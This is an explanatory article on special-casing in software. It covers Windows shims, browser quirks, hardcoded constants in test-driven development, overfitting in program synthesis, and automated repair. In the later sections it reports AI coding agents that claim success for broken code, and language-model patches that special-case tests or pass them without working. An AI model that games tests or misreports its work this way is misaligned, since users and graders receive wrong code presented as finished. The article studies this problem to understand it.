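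In *Behind the scenes on how Windows 95 application compatibility patched broken programs* (2025), Chen explains a patch he wrote for a sound card driver. Windows identified the driver by the expected Windows version in its header, 3.1, and its exact file size, 23,792 bytes. The patch replaced two bytes with an instruction to jump 21 bytes ahead, which skipped part of a logging function that was corrupting the processor's registers.

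Windows XP moved many of these workarounds out of the core system files. Microsoft calls the newer kind of fix a shim, and it works like this:

1. When a program starts, Windows looks for it in a database of known programs. OpenRCE's *Secrets of the Application Compatilibity Database (SDB) Part 1* counted more than 5,000 programs in the Windows Vista version.
2. Windows compares the program's file with the entries. According to Microsoft's *Application Compatibility Database*, an entry can specify the file's name, size, checksum, version and date, and other files that should be in the same folder. The entry for the game StarCraft gives a file name, a timestamp and a checksum.
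3. If an entry matches, Windows either shows a message about the problem or applies a fix.
4. To apply a fix, Windows changes the program's import table, which holds the addresses of the Windows functions that the program calls. It replaces the address of the troublesome function with the address of the shim.
5. When the program calls that function, the shim runs instead. It can return its own answer, or change something and then call the real function.

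Microsoft's *Using the WinXPSP2VersionLie Fix* describes a compatibility fix, or shim, for programs that won't start unless they detect a specific version of Windows. The shim intercepts several functions that report the version and makes one of them, GetVersion, always return the hexadecimal constant 0a280105. The last two bytes, read from right to left, give 5.1, the internal version number of Windows XP, and the first two, 0a28, give the build number, 2600 in decimal. A program that requires Windows XP will then start on Windows 7. Microsoft advises programmers to avoid the problem by accepting any version at or above the one their program needs.

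The constant gives the wrong Windows version on every computer that needs the fix. Other shims are closer to ordinary calculations. One in Microsoft's *Compatibility Fixes for Windows 10, Windows 8, Windows 7, and Windows Vista* helps programs that report too little disk space when there is plenty. It gives them the true amount up to 2 GB, and 2 GB for anything larger. These programs probably store the number of free bytes as a signed 32-bit integer, which turns negative at 2 GB. The same shim should work for any program with that fault, even though the database applies it only to programs on its list. A few of Microsoft's fixes serve just one program. For example, the AoaMp4Converter fix corrects a display problem in a video converter.

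A shim runs with the same permissions as the program it fixes. It can report that the user is an administrator, so that the program passes an unnecessary check, but it can't grant administrator rights. Microsoft's *Understanding Shims* notes that the program's developers could always make the same fix in their own code.

### The SimCity story

The best-known story about these fixes concerns the game SimCity. Joel Spolsky told it in *Strategy Letter II* (2000), on his website Joel on Software. Jon Ross, who wrote the game's Windows 3.x version, had told him that it accidentally read memory just after freeing it for other uses. This did no harm on Windows 3.x, because the contents stayed where they were, but the game failed on test versions of Windows 95. Microsoft traced the bug and added code that checked whether SimCity was running and, if so, stopped Windows from freeing memory right away.

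Spolsky told the story again in *How Microsoft Lost the API War* (2004), but there he said the bug was harmless on DOS and caused crashes under Windows. The first version is more plausible, since Ross wrote the game for Windows 3.x. Later retellings, including Slashdot's *Windows 95 went the extra mile to ensure compatibility of SimCity*, rely on Spolsky. The story is therefore second-hand and some of its details are doubtful, although the fix resembles others that Microsoft has documented.

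### Websites and hardware

Browsers have similar lists for websites. The special cases in WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, are called quirks, and many of those in Firefox are called interventions. The Linux kernel has quirk tables for hardware, including one for USB devices.

| | What identifies the target | Who maintains the list | When an entry stops applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows shims | File attributes such as name, size and checksum | Microsoft, though organizations can add their own databases | Usually when a new version of the program no longer matches |
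| WebKit quirks | Mostly the site's domain name, plus simple checks | WebKit's developers | When the site works without it and a developer removes it |
| Firefox interventions | The website or web service | Mozilla | When the site works without it, or Firefox gains the missing feature |
| Linux USB quirks | The device's vendor and product numbers | The kernel's USB developers | Rarely, because devices already sold seldom change |

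WebKit's list is in its source code, in a file called Quirks.cpp. Mozilla's *Compatibility/System Addon/Interventions* describes a quicker method, in which Firefox keeps the fixes in a built-in extension that Mozilla can update within hours. One intervention removes an extra scrollbar from the speaker notes in Google's presentation editor. Another repaired a map on the travel site vio.com, and a developer removed the intervention after noticing that the map worked without it.

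The USB quirk table in Linux includes an entry for two old HP scanners, the 5300C and 5370C, which share the vendor number 03f0 and the product number 0701. The kernel normally reads a text description from a device by asking for 255 bytes, the most it could need. For these scanners, it asks for the length first and then requests exactly that many bytes. A user can switch a quirk on or off for a particular device when the computer starts.

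### Why a fix for one program can be enough

The scanner entry doesn't help with other scanners that have the same fault, and the SimCity code helps only people who play SimCity. Both generalize as poorly as the five-case prime program. However, the SimCity fix achieved its whole purpose by letting people play a game they had bought and wanted to play, whereas the test at 7919 was useful only as evidence of how the prime program handled other numbers.

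The SimCity fix applies whenever anyone plays the game, whatever city they build. That distinguishes it from test special-casing, even though SimCity probably got the fix because the game failed a test.

GetVersion should return the version of Windows, but Microsoft also requires a new release to keep existing programs running, and these two aims conflict for a program that accepts only Windows XP. In *Why not just block the apps that rely on undocumented behavior?*, Chen gives the commercial reason for putting the old program first. He recalls a survey in which nearly every company had at least one program that Windows had to support before the company would upgrade. Often the employee who wrote the program had left, and sometimes the company no longer had the source code. When Chen phoned game makers about problems on Windows 95, they had no interest in fixing games that had already stopped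 selling.

Because an entry names its target, maintainers can record why it is there and check whether anyone still needs it. Each Firefox intervention links to a bug report, and a user can turn it off on the about:compat page to see whether the site has been repaired. WebKit's developers can likewise turn off many of its quirks in Web Inspector. The same removal check works for fast paths, but if disabling a compatibility fix changes nothing, the fix is probably obsolete and maintainers can delete it.

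Records of why a compatibility fix was added help engineers remove it later. In *Document Quirks.cpp with original bugs* (2023), Karl Dubost, an Apple engineer, reported that the origin of a WebKit quirk was hard to find, so engineers who wanted to remove one had trouble reproducing the original problem. He added comments to the source code identifying the bugs.

### The case against them

These lists tend to grow, and old entries are hard to remove. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, used to include a stylesheet with workarounds for KHTML, the engine from which WebKit descends. According to *MediaWiki workaround* (2009), these workarounds started to break pages after WebKit's developers corrected a fault. MediaWiki deleted the stylesheet, but many sites would never install the update, so WebKit needed a quirk to handle the old workarounds.

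Maintainers reduce the clutter by keeping fixes separate from the main code, as Microsoft does with shims, and by checking whether old ones are still needed. According to Otsukare's *site interventions and webdriver* (2021), Firefox's testers did much of this checking by hand, visiting the affected sites without the patches before each release cycle for interventions.

A more serious objection is that the fixes leave faulty programs unrepaired. Spolsky wrote that many engineers thought a program that broke the rules should stop working after an upgrade, and that Apple had long taken this view with the Macintosh. Zona-M's *Browsers and websites should be PUBLIC, not private roads* (2021) makes a similar argument against WebKit's quirks, saying that carmakers have to build cars that meet the rules of the road and nobody rebuilds the road to suit a defective car. New programs can also come to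 depend on fixes meant for old ones, as Chen complained in *The long and sad story of the Shell Folders key* (2003).

Microsoft tried to limit the damage by attaching conditions to its fixes. Before patching a program for Windows 95, it got the vendor's written permission and asked the vendor to promise to fix the next version, which would not get the patch. In *Application compatibility layers are there for the customer, not for the program* (2010), Chen describes a customer whose program failed on Windows Vista but ran in Windows XP compatibility mode, and who wanted the program's installer to turn that mode on automatically. Chen replies that "the knob is there for the customer, not for the program" and that the customer should find and fix the fault. Chen (2015) describes a vendor who asked Microsoft to accommodate its use of unsupported functions. Microsoft refused, and Chen notes that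 the vendor was still supporting the program and had plenty of time to repair it.

These conditions work only when somebody is able and willing to repair the program. If the program has been abandoned, it will usually stop running unless the fix is permanent.

Named fixes can also be unfair to developers whose products aren't on the list. Chen discusses an awkward case in *Why is the name of the Microsoft Wireless Notebook Presenter Mouse 8000* (2025), involving a mouse that Microsoft itself sold. Bluetooth devices must send their names in the UTF-8 encoding, but this mouse sends the ® sign as a single byte from an older encoding, which makes the whole name invalid. Windows has a table of correct names for devices that report theirs wrongly, and this mouse is the only entry.

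Chen denied that this was favouritism and said Windows contains many fixes for bad hardware, most of which don't reveal a product's name. A reader replied that Windows could skip any invalid character and keep the rest of the name, which would help every manufacturer that made the same mistake. Another reader, who had worked with the Bluetooth team, said nobody had reported this fault in other devices.

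The first reader's approach is fairer where it's possible, and it can also shorten the list. When Firefox gained basic support for a non-standard way of styling scrollbars, a Mozilla bug report listed six interventions that should no longer be needed. But no general rule about version numbers will fix a program that runs only when it detects Windows XP. Fixes for particular programs also tend to favour popular ones, since Microsoft's testers looked for faults in popular applications. The maintainers can fairly answer that this helps the most users, but it doesn't help a small developer whose program breaks.

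Matching on a name can help users or mislead them. The check that recognizes StarCraft by its timestamp and checksum could just as easily recognize a benchmark, and some graphics drivers and compilers have contained code that does so. A fix for StarCraft helps people who want to run the game. But people usually run a benchmark to learn how fast other programs will run, so special treatment for the benchmark misleads them and benefits the company whose product gets the higher score.

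## Hardcoded return values in test-driven development

In test-driven development (TDD), programmers write each test before the code it checks. They often make a new test pass by hardcoding the answer it expects, then replace that answer with a calculation a few minutes later. The programmer Kent Beck explains the method in *Test-Driven Development* (2002). It repeats a short cycle, named after the red and green bars that testing tools display:

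1. Red: write a small test and watch it fail.
2. Green: make the test pass quickly, "committing whatever sins necessary in the process".
3. Refactor: remove any duplication that the quick solution created. Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does.

### Three ways to make a test pass

If the programmer already knows the right code and can type it quickly, Beck recommends doing so, which he calls the obvious implementation. Otherwise, the programmer can "fake it" by returning a constant and gradually turning it into an expression with variables, as the book's chapter *Green Bar Patterns* describes. Beck's most cautious method is triangulation, in which the programmer generalizes the code only after writing at least two examples. The name comes from locating a radio signal by taking its direction from two stations.

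Beck's main example is a program that handles money. One of its early tasks, simplified into a Python function, is to multiply the price of a share by the number of shares. The programmer starts with a test:

```python
assert total(5, 2) == 10
```

The test fails because the function doesn't exist yet. The quickest way to make it pass is to return the expected answer:

```python
def total(price, shares):
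    return 10
```

This is wrong for every purchase that doesn't happen to cost $10. To triangulate, the programmer adds a second test:

```python
assert total(5, 3) == 15
```

No constant can pass both tests, so the programmer generalizes:

```python
def total(price, shares):
    return price * shares
```

The second test rules out a constant, but it doesn't rule out every wrong function. Either of these would also pass:

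```python
def total(price, shares):
    if shares == 3:
        return 15
    return 10

def total(price, shares):
    return 5 * shares
```

The version with stored answers resembles the five-case prime program, and the other version is correct only for $5 shares. Both would fail a test that also changed the price, such as `total(7, 3) == 21`. But the programmer could pass that test by adding a branch that returns 21, and could do the same for every later test.

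### Removing the duplication

The refactoring step is what rules out the extra branches. Programmers usually look for duplication between two pieces of code, but Beck also looks for it between the code and the test. The 10 in the function duplicates the 5 and the 2 in the test, because he got it by multiplying them in his head. Writing out the multiplication makes this visible, and he can then replace each number with the variable that holds it:

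```python
return 10
return 5 * 2
return price * 2
return price * shares
```

The test passes after every change, and the last line contains no data from the test. Applying the same changes to the version with stored answers turns both of its branches into `price * shares`, so the `if` is no longer needed.

One test is enough for this method, and Beck triangulates only when he can't see how to generalize. But the programmer has to know where the 10 came from. Somebody who saw only the test might read the 10 as 5 + 5 and write `price + price`, which also passes. The specification shows that the 10 is a price multiplied by a number of shares.

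Beck's review draft, *Test-driven development* (2002), admits that the rules for removing this kind of duplication can seem vague. The rules for triangulation look clearer, but Beck jokes that they create an infinite loop. Once the general code is in place, the second test is redundant, so a programmer could delete it. Returning the constant would then pass the remaining test, and the programmer would need another test to get rid of the constant.

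The draft credits Steve Freeman with a more useful description of the problem, which is that the code depends on the test, so neither can change without the other. The aim is to write another sensible test without having to change the code. `price * shares` meets that standard, unlike `return 10`. A held-out test checks much the same thing, using an input that somebody else chose.

### From constants to general code

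Robert C. Martin's slogan for this progression is "As the tests get more specific, the code gets more generic." Martin (2013) says in *The Transformation Priority Premise* that he invented it to stop TDD students from writing code that mirrors the tests. His example of such code is a function for finding prime factors that has a separate branch for each input (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), each returning a stored list.

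He builds the function differently, changing a small part of the code whenever a test fails:

- For 1, the function returns an empty list.
- For 2, an `if` adds 2 to the list when n is greater than 1.
- For 3, the number added changes from 2 to n.
- For 4, a new `if` checks whether n is divisible by 2. If so, it adds 2 to the list and halves n.
- For 8, that `if` becomes a `while`, so the division repeats.
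- For 9, the outer `if` becomes a `while` as well.

The last test also requires divisors other than 2. With a variable for the divisor and some tidying, the result in Python is:

```python
def prime_factors(n):
    factors = []
    d = 2
    while n > 1:
        while n % d == 0:
            factors.append(d)
            n //= d
        d += 1
    return factors
```

Martin's tests don't include 91, but the function correctly returns 7 and 13 for that input. The version with a branch for each test would have no branch for 91.

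Martin calls changes like these transformations. Unlike refactorings, they change what the code does, and each makes some part of it more general. His list runs roughly from simple to complex:

1. No code becomes code that returns nothing.
2. Nothing becomes a constant.
3. A simple constant becomes a more complex one.
4. A constant becomes a variable or an argument.
5. One statement becomes several.
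6. A single path becomes two, through an `if`.
7. A single value becomes an array.
8. An array becomes a container.
9. A statement becomes recursion, in which a function calls itself.
10. An `if` becomes a `while`.
11. An expression becomes a function or an algorithm.
12. A variable receives a new value.

The Transformation Priority Premise is that programmers should prefer changes near the top of the list and choose tests that those changes can satisfy. Martin thinks this keeps them from getting stuck on a test that forces them to rewrite the whole function.

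He tries it on a function that breaks text into lines of limited width. In his first attempt, he replaces every space with a line break, which works for two words but gets him stuck when a test has three. In the second attempt, he postpones the two-word test and starts with a single word that is too long for the line. The test expects "longword", at a width of 4, to become "long" and "word" on separate lines. In Python, his code amounts to this:

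```python
if len(s) <= width:
    return s
return "long\nword"
```

The last line returns the test's expected answer for any text that is too long. Martin writes, "This might look like a cheat; but it's not". He immediately adds a test with "longerword" at a width of 6 and replaces the constant with code that splits the text at the given width.

The premise is a rule of thumb supported by little evidence beyond worked examples. Martin says his transformations are "informal at best", that they are probably not the right ones, and that their order is unlikely to be correct. *Classic TDD III*, a book chapter on the premise, opens with an experienced TDD user who had never heard of it.

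The premise can also lead to the habit that Martin wanted to prevent. In another post, *Fib. The T-P Premise* (2013), he describes Guilherme Silveira's attempt to apply it to the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the previous two. With tests such as those for the first seven values, Silveira first wrote a series of cases that returned the tested answers. Martin agrees that this is wrong. The premise's order may be part of the cause, because it ranks another `if` above the recursion or loop that would calculate the sequence.

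Martin hopes that a sequence of tests and formally defined transformations might one day amount to a proof of correctness. But the Fibonacci tests fit both the list of cases and the real sequence, so they could not prove either one correct. Some program synthesis systems automate a similar process, revising a program whenever they find an input it gets wrong.

### Why programmers accept a false answer

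Martin starts another exercise, a bowling scorer, with a test in which the player knocks down no pins. He makes it pass with `return 0`, and his students groan. He used to defend this partly as a way to check the test itself, which should pass when given a known right answer. Los Techies' *Effective Tests* (2011) recommends faking partly because it can show how little a test checks. If a trivial answer passes, somebody could later break the real code in the same way without any test failing.

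Beck gives two other reasons in the draft. A programmer with a passing test can refactor with confidence, because a mistake will make the test fail. Starting from one concrete example also keeps the programmer from worrying about problems that may never arise.

These benefits would not excuse a wrong answer in finished software, but the step is acceptable because the constant is temporary, so nobody should be relying on it. *Green Bar Patterns* allows a quick solution that the programmer wouldn't want to live with "for even an hour". The programmer also knows that the constant is fake, so they don't mistake the passing test for evidence that the function works.

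The programmer who hardcodes a return value also writes the next test, so they know how to expose the constant and have the chance to do it. Beck says programmers must write their own tests because they can't wait for somebody else to do it 20 times a day. When Martin returned "long" and "word", he already knew that a different long word would break the function, and he chose one for his next test.

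Beck treats a passing test as the point where he can start cleaning up the code. At one stage in his money example, a function that should add amounts just returns $10, which is enough to pass a test that adds $5 and $5. Beck says he can't mark the test as done until he has removed the duplication between the $10 in the function and the $5 + $5 in the test.

### When no further test is coming

Beck has also used the method with AI coding agents. According to Aktagon's *Augmented Coding* (2025), a summary of his approach, he told the agent to take the next test from a written plan and write only enough code to make it pass. He watched the intermediate results and stepped in when the work went off course. His warning signs included deleted tests, unnecessary loops and features he hadn't requested. `return 10` would be a reasonable response to the first test in such a plan, because Beck could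 see it and the next test would fail until the agent replaced it.

When a grader scores only a model's final submission, the constant is no longer temporary. The person who receives the code may not know that the answer is false, even if the model does. Held-out tests run too late for the model to fix the code, and without them the constant may go unnoticed until a user gets a wrong total.

If the model can run code, it can still benefit from the cycle by hardcoding the first return value, writing more tests of its own, and generalizing the function before submitting it. A reviewer who finds `return 10` halfway through the transcript shouldn't count it as test special-casing if the submitted function multiplies the price by the number of shares. Penalizing every temporary constant would discourage a method that human programmers use for good reasons.

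The same line can therefore be legitimate in one saved version of a program, or commit, and not in another. Suppose a programmer makes these three commits:

| Commit message | Body of `total` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "First test passes, result still faked" | `return 10` | Legitimate, because the message says that the work is unfinished |
| "Calculate totals" | `return price * shares` | Legitimate, because the function does what the message claims |
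| "Calculate totals, ready for release" | `return 10` | Not legitimate, because the message claims that the function works |

The first and last rows have identical code and tests, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart by running the test or reading the function. The reviewer has to know whether the author claims to have finished. The evidence might be a commit message, an open item on a to-do list, or the model's closing message to the user. When a task asks for a complete solution, submitting code without comment amounts to claiming that it meets the specification.

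A model that runs out of time can submit a partial solution honestly by telling the user which inputs the function handles. The function would fail the specification, but the user would know that it needed more work. A comment beside the constant, like those Claude 3.7 Sonnet often added to its special cases, is a weaker disclosure because the user may never open the file. It also does little good if the model claims success in its closing message. *staying out of the genie tarpit*, a post about Beck's more recent writing on AI agents, complains that the agents claim success even when the code doesn't work at all.

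Unfinished code is safer if it stops with an error on inputs it can't handle:

```python
def total(price, shares):
    if (price, shares) == (5, 2):
        return 10
    raise NotImplementedError
```

This still special-cases the test, but anyone who tries another purchase will immediately see that the function is incomplete. `return 10` gives no such warning. The line is acceptable when the programmer writes it, but if they leave after the first test and a colleague releases the program, customers will get wrong totals.

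## Overfitting to examples in program synthesis and repair

Inductive program synthesis means building a program automatically from examples, usually pairs of an input and the correct output. A synthesizer faces the same difficulty as the programmer whose Fibonacci function returned a stored answer for each test. Suppose the examples are (x1, y1) to (xm, ym), and they are consistent, which means that no input appears with two different outputs. A program of this form always satisfies them:

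```python
def f(x):
    if x == x1: return y1
    if x == x2: return y2
    ...
    if x == xm: return ym
    return anything
```

The last line can return any value or call any other function. So for any input outside the examples, and any output, there is a program that fits the examples and returns that output. Some language models respond to such tasks this way, listing the labels of the examples instead of finding a rule. Unless the examples cover the whole domain, they can't identify the intended program, so the synthesizer needs another basis for choosing, such as a fuller specification to check programs against or a preference for some programs over others.

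### Learning from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) relies on a fuller specification. It has two components, a learner that proposes programs and an oracle that checks them, often with an automatic theorem prover:

1. The learner proposes a program that agrees with all the examples so far. At the start there are none.
2. The oracle checks the program against the specification for every possible input.
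3. If the program is correct, the process stops. Otherwise the oracle returns a counterexample, which is an input that the program gets wrong, together with a correct output.
4. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and proposes another program.

Suppose the specification requires a number that is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The learner can use x, y, the number 1, addition, comparisons and conditional expressions. It tries shorter expressions first, and variables before numbers.

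| Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | (0, 1) | 1 |
| `y` | (1, 0) | 1 |
| `1` | (0, 0) | 0 |
| `x + y` | (1, 1) | 1 |
| `x if x >= y else y` | None | |

The third candidate is a hardcoded answer, and the fourth is a plausible but wrong rule. If the learner could not use 1 or addition, it would skip both and reach the right program after two counterexamples.

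The learner could also build an if-chain. For the prime task, it might start with `return False` and add a branch for each counterexample. The oracle would have to supply all 78,498 primes in the domain before it accepted the program, which by then would be a complete table. With infinitely many inputs, this learner might never finish.

### Why a richer language needs more examples

Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, studied this effect in tools that take a logical specification and a grammar, which is the set of expressions the program may use. They measure the potential for overfitting, written Ω. For a problem S and a set of examples Z:

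- Ω(S, Z) is the number of expressions in the grammar that agree with every example in Z but do not solve S.

After the first two counterexamples in the table, Ω is positive because `1` and `x + y` both fit. In the smaller grammar, Ω is zero. Enlarging a grammar never reduces Ω, because the larger grammar still contains every expression that fitted the examples.

The paper's "no free lunch" theorem puts a limit on every learner. Let X be a finite set of inputs, Y a finite set of outputs, and m a number smaller than |X|, the number of inputs. Suppose the grammar can express more than this many different functions:

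t = Σ |X|! · |Y|^i / (|X| − i)!, summed from i = 0 to m

Suppose there are t possible sequences of m or fewer counterexamples. If the grammar can express more than t functions, then for any learner there is a solvable problem that it cannot solve with m or fewer counterexamples, although some other learner could. This is because a deterministic learner proposes only one program after each sequence, so it cannot propose all of those functions. With four inputs, yes-or-no answers and at most one counterexample, t is 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. There are 16 functions from four inputs to yes or no, so if the grammar can express them all, the learner will miss at least seven.

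A second theorem uses a similar count. There are |X|! · |Y|^m / (m! · (|X| − m)!) possible sets of m examples. If every function had a set of m examples that only it fitted, there could be no more functions than sets. So a grammar that can express more functions than that must contain at least one that no set of m examples can distinguish from all the others. The paper's versions for infinite input sets require uncountably many functions. Finite expressions over a finite alphabet can't provide that many, so those versions don't apply to ordinary programming languages.

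Padhi and colleagues then tested five synthesis tools on 180 problems that required finding a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop and helps prove that the program is right. They ran each tool with six grammars, from simple equality comparisons to arbitrary integer arithmetic, with a 30-minute limit. As the grammars grew, every tool failed on more problems that it could solve with a simpler grammar. Allowing multiplication by a constant made one tool, CVC4, fail on 21 such problems.

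On one problem, their own tool, LoopInvGen, needed 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with a grammar of simple inequalities. With the richest grammar, it needed 88 rounds and 68 seconds, and it tried conditions such as (m − n)(x − y) = 1, which had little to do with the loop. The simplest grammar could not express a solution, so a grammar can also be too small.

Overfitting explains only part of the slowdown. Padhi and colleagues compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem and found that the richer grammar was slower in 65% of them. The number of rounds stayed the same in 67% of the slower cases, which suggests that the search was larger but made no extra wrong guesses. It rose in another 27%.

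Their remedy was to search several grammars at once. Running a copy of the tool for each grammar does this but uses a lot of computing power. Hybrid enumeration does it in a single search and builds each expression only once. It estimates that a grammar with c components has c^n expressions of size n, and starts with the smallest groups. For example, it tries expressions of size 2 from a grammar with eight components (8^2 = 64) before those of size 3 from a grammar with five (5^3 = 125). On problems from a 2018 competition, LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration solved 117 in 429 seconds. The winner, a version of LoopInvGen tuned for the competition, had solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

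In all these experiments, a wrong guess wasted time but could not end up in the final program, because the oracle would reject it. Programming by example lacks this protection because the examples are the entire specification. Every program that fits them counts as a solution, and Padhi and colleagues say their definition of overfitting does not apply. Their remedy may still help, since they cite work by Inala and Singh in which searching small grammars first reduced the number of examples needed to find a program that worked on unseen data.

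### Preferring simple programs

The simplest preference is for the shortest program that fits the examples. With only one example, this can select the wrong program, because `return 10` is shorter than `return price * shares`. But an if-chain gets longer with every example, while a general rule stays the same length. In the prime task, identifying a number below a million takes 20 bits and recording its answer takes one more, so a list of answers takes 21 bits per example. A 100-bit rule is shorter than the list once there are five examples.

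The minimum description length principle allows for exceptions. It chooses the program P that minimizes the total of two lengths:

(bits to describe P) + (bits to describe the examples that P gets wrong)

One mistaken example, such as the broken test for the integral function, then takes a fixed number of bits to record as an exception, and the synthesizer can do this without changing the rule.

A program's length is a crude guide to whether it does what the user wants, so some systems learn which programs to prefer. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, fills in a column after the user types an example or two. If the user types "Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace", the program FlashFill generates might return the last word, the second word, characters 5 to 12, or always "Lovelace". For "Grace Hopper", these programs return "Hopper", "Hopper", "e Hopper" and "Lovelace". Microsoft's researchers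 scored such programs on features of their structure. They learned the weights from a collection of tasks, so that programs that fitted all of a task's examples ranked above those that fitted only the first few. The ranking works well when a new task resembles the ones it was learned from, but it is still a guess about what the user intends.

### How many examples a program needs

A result from learning theory, often called the Occam bound, shows why short programs deserve more trust. Let H be a finite class of programs, chosen before anyone sees the examples, and let |H| be the number of programs in it. Let m examples be drawn independently at random from the inputs that matter. Call a program bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of those inputs.

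1. A bad program gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. It gets all m right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. H contains at most |H| bad programs, so the probability that any of them passes is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
4. To keep this probability at or below δ, we need |H| · e^(−εm) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

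There are 2^100 possible 100-bit programs, and the natural logarithm of 2^100 is 69.3. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10 × (69.3 + 3.0), or about 720 examples. If a 100-bit program passes that many, we can be 95% confident that it is right on at least 90% of inputs, however the synthesizer found it.

A table that uses 21 bits for each example can never meet the bound. It takes 21m bits, so ln|H| is about 14.6m, and the formula requires m to be at least 146m + 30. Collecting more examples doesn't help because the table grows with them. At this value of ε, a program can eventually satisfy the bound only if it grows by at most about 0.14 bits per example.

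A program that fails to meet the bound can still be correct. The full table of primes, for example, fails it but gives the right answer on every input. Failing the bound means only that passing the examples is no evidence for the program, so the table needs some other justification.

The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. The trial-division program is about 1,300 bits long, so it needs about 9,000 examples at the same settings. But only 7.8% of numbers below a million are prime, so a program that always returns False also meets the 90% accuracy standard. To rule out errors on more than one input in a million, ε would have to be 0.000001, and the bound would require about 900 million examples, although the domain contains only one million numbers.

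Far fewer tests are needed if they are drawn after the program is finished. There is then only one program to consider, so |H| is 1, and 30 random tests give the same assurance as 720 examples did for the 100-bit class. Research on automated program repair shows how much difference independent tests can make.

### Patches that pass the tests

A repair tool takes a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test and searches for a change that makes every test pass. One well-known tool, GenProg, deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the program and keeps the variants that pass the most tests.

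GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined its patches and those of two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. Some test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, regardless of its output. With the scripts corrected, GenProg had patches that passed the tests for 18 defects and correct patches for two.

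| Tool | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a patch that passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | New tool | 27 | 3 |

Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to a single change that deletes functionality, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. If the only failing test exercises a feature that no other test covers, deleting the feature can make all the tests pass. Qi and colleagues built Kali, which only deletes functionality, and it did at least as well as the other tools. Some of GenProg's patches removed useful features or introduced security holes.

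When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed each wrong patch and ran GenProg again, it found no patches, correct or incorrect. They suggest that GenProg may be unable to make the changes a correct patch needs, or that its search is too inefficient to find them.

In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used separate tests for repairing programs and evaluating the repairs. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming course. For each assignment, the instructor wrote one test suite from the requirements, and the researchers derived another, mostly automatically, from a correct solution. When GenProg repaired programs using the instructor's tests, the median patch passed 75% of the other suite. For programs that already passed most of their tests, repair tended to break at least as much as it fixed.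 The students' own fixes also overfitted, with no statistically significant difference from the tools' patches.

One program was supposed to return the median of three numbers, but it returned nothing for inputs such as (2, 0, 1). GenProg, this time using the automatically derived tests, moved one condition so that the program contained this line:

```c
if (n2 < n1) return n3;
```

Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the median. The patched program passed all six. For (6, 2, 8), which the original program had handled correctly, it returned 8 instead of 6. It passed five of the instructor's seven tests, while the original had passed six. The patched line contains no answer copied from a test, so a reviewer looking for hardcoded values would find none.

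Lo, Le Goues and two colleagues found that tools that build repairs by program synthesis also overfit, in various ways.

### Repair with language models

Language models can write far more varied patches than GenProg could, and they can read a description of the problem as well as the tests. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models' patches still overfit. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, with hidden tests taken from the developers' fixes. For 449 of these problems, the researchers had one system write a patch and another write a test from the problem description.

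Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the generated test, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the failure rate was 33.0%. A patch could fail because the generated test was wrong or because the patch was too narrow, and the study did not separate these causes.

The researchers then let the model revise patches that had failed the generated test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 more patches passed that test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. In one problem, a website displayed stored data with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The revised patch handled the generated test's example but displayed an empty placeholder for data it couldn't convert, and it failed a hidden test that required the data to be displayed. When the researchers hid the generated test and told the model only whether its patch had passed, more than half of the newly passing patches still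 failed the hidden tests.

Ahmed and colleagues also gave the models the hidden tests to see whether better tests would prevent overfitting. Of the patches that passed these tests, 5.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke other behavior that the project's older tests checked. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so these rates may not apply to current models.

More recent results on stronger systems suggest that hidden tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 11,041 patches that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems. The patches came from the top 30 systems on the benchmark's leaderboard. The researchers used language models to write tests for code that the official tests missed. They also generated wrong patches that still passed and wrote further tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected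 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) and lowered the leading system's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One official test checked that a database password reached another program, but it used only a text password. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion that a numeric password would need. Those patches are wrong only if the specification allows numeric passwords. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that demanded more than the problem required, but they relied on language models for many of those judgements, so some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistaken. The survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (August 2026) listed overfitting to test suites among the persistent risks of automated repair.

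### Where simplicity misleads

GenProg's developers hoped that trimming patches to the smallest change that still passed would reduce overfitting, because a small change leaves less room for special-casing the tests. Smith and colleagues compared trimmed and untrimmed patches and found no significant difference on the held-out tests. Overfitting can take very little code, since deleting a feature is about the smallest change possible and the wrong line in the median program is only 23 characters long. The Occam bound doesn't contradict this, because a handful of tests is far too few for it to guarantee anything, even about a short program.

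Long programs can also be right. Some only look complicated because they contain data that a short rule can reproduce, such as the CRC-32 table and the full table of primes. Measuring source code length would penalize both tables unfairly. The length of the shortest program that does the same thing would be a better measure, but no algorithm can find that program in general.

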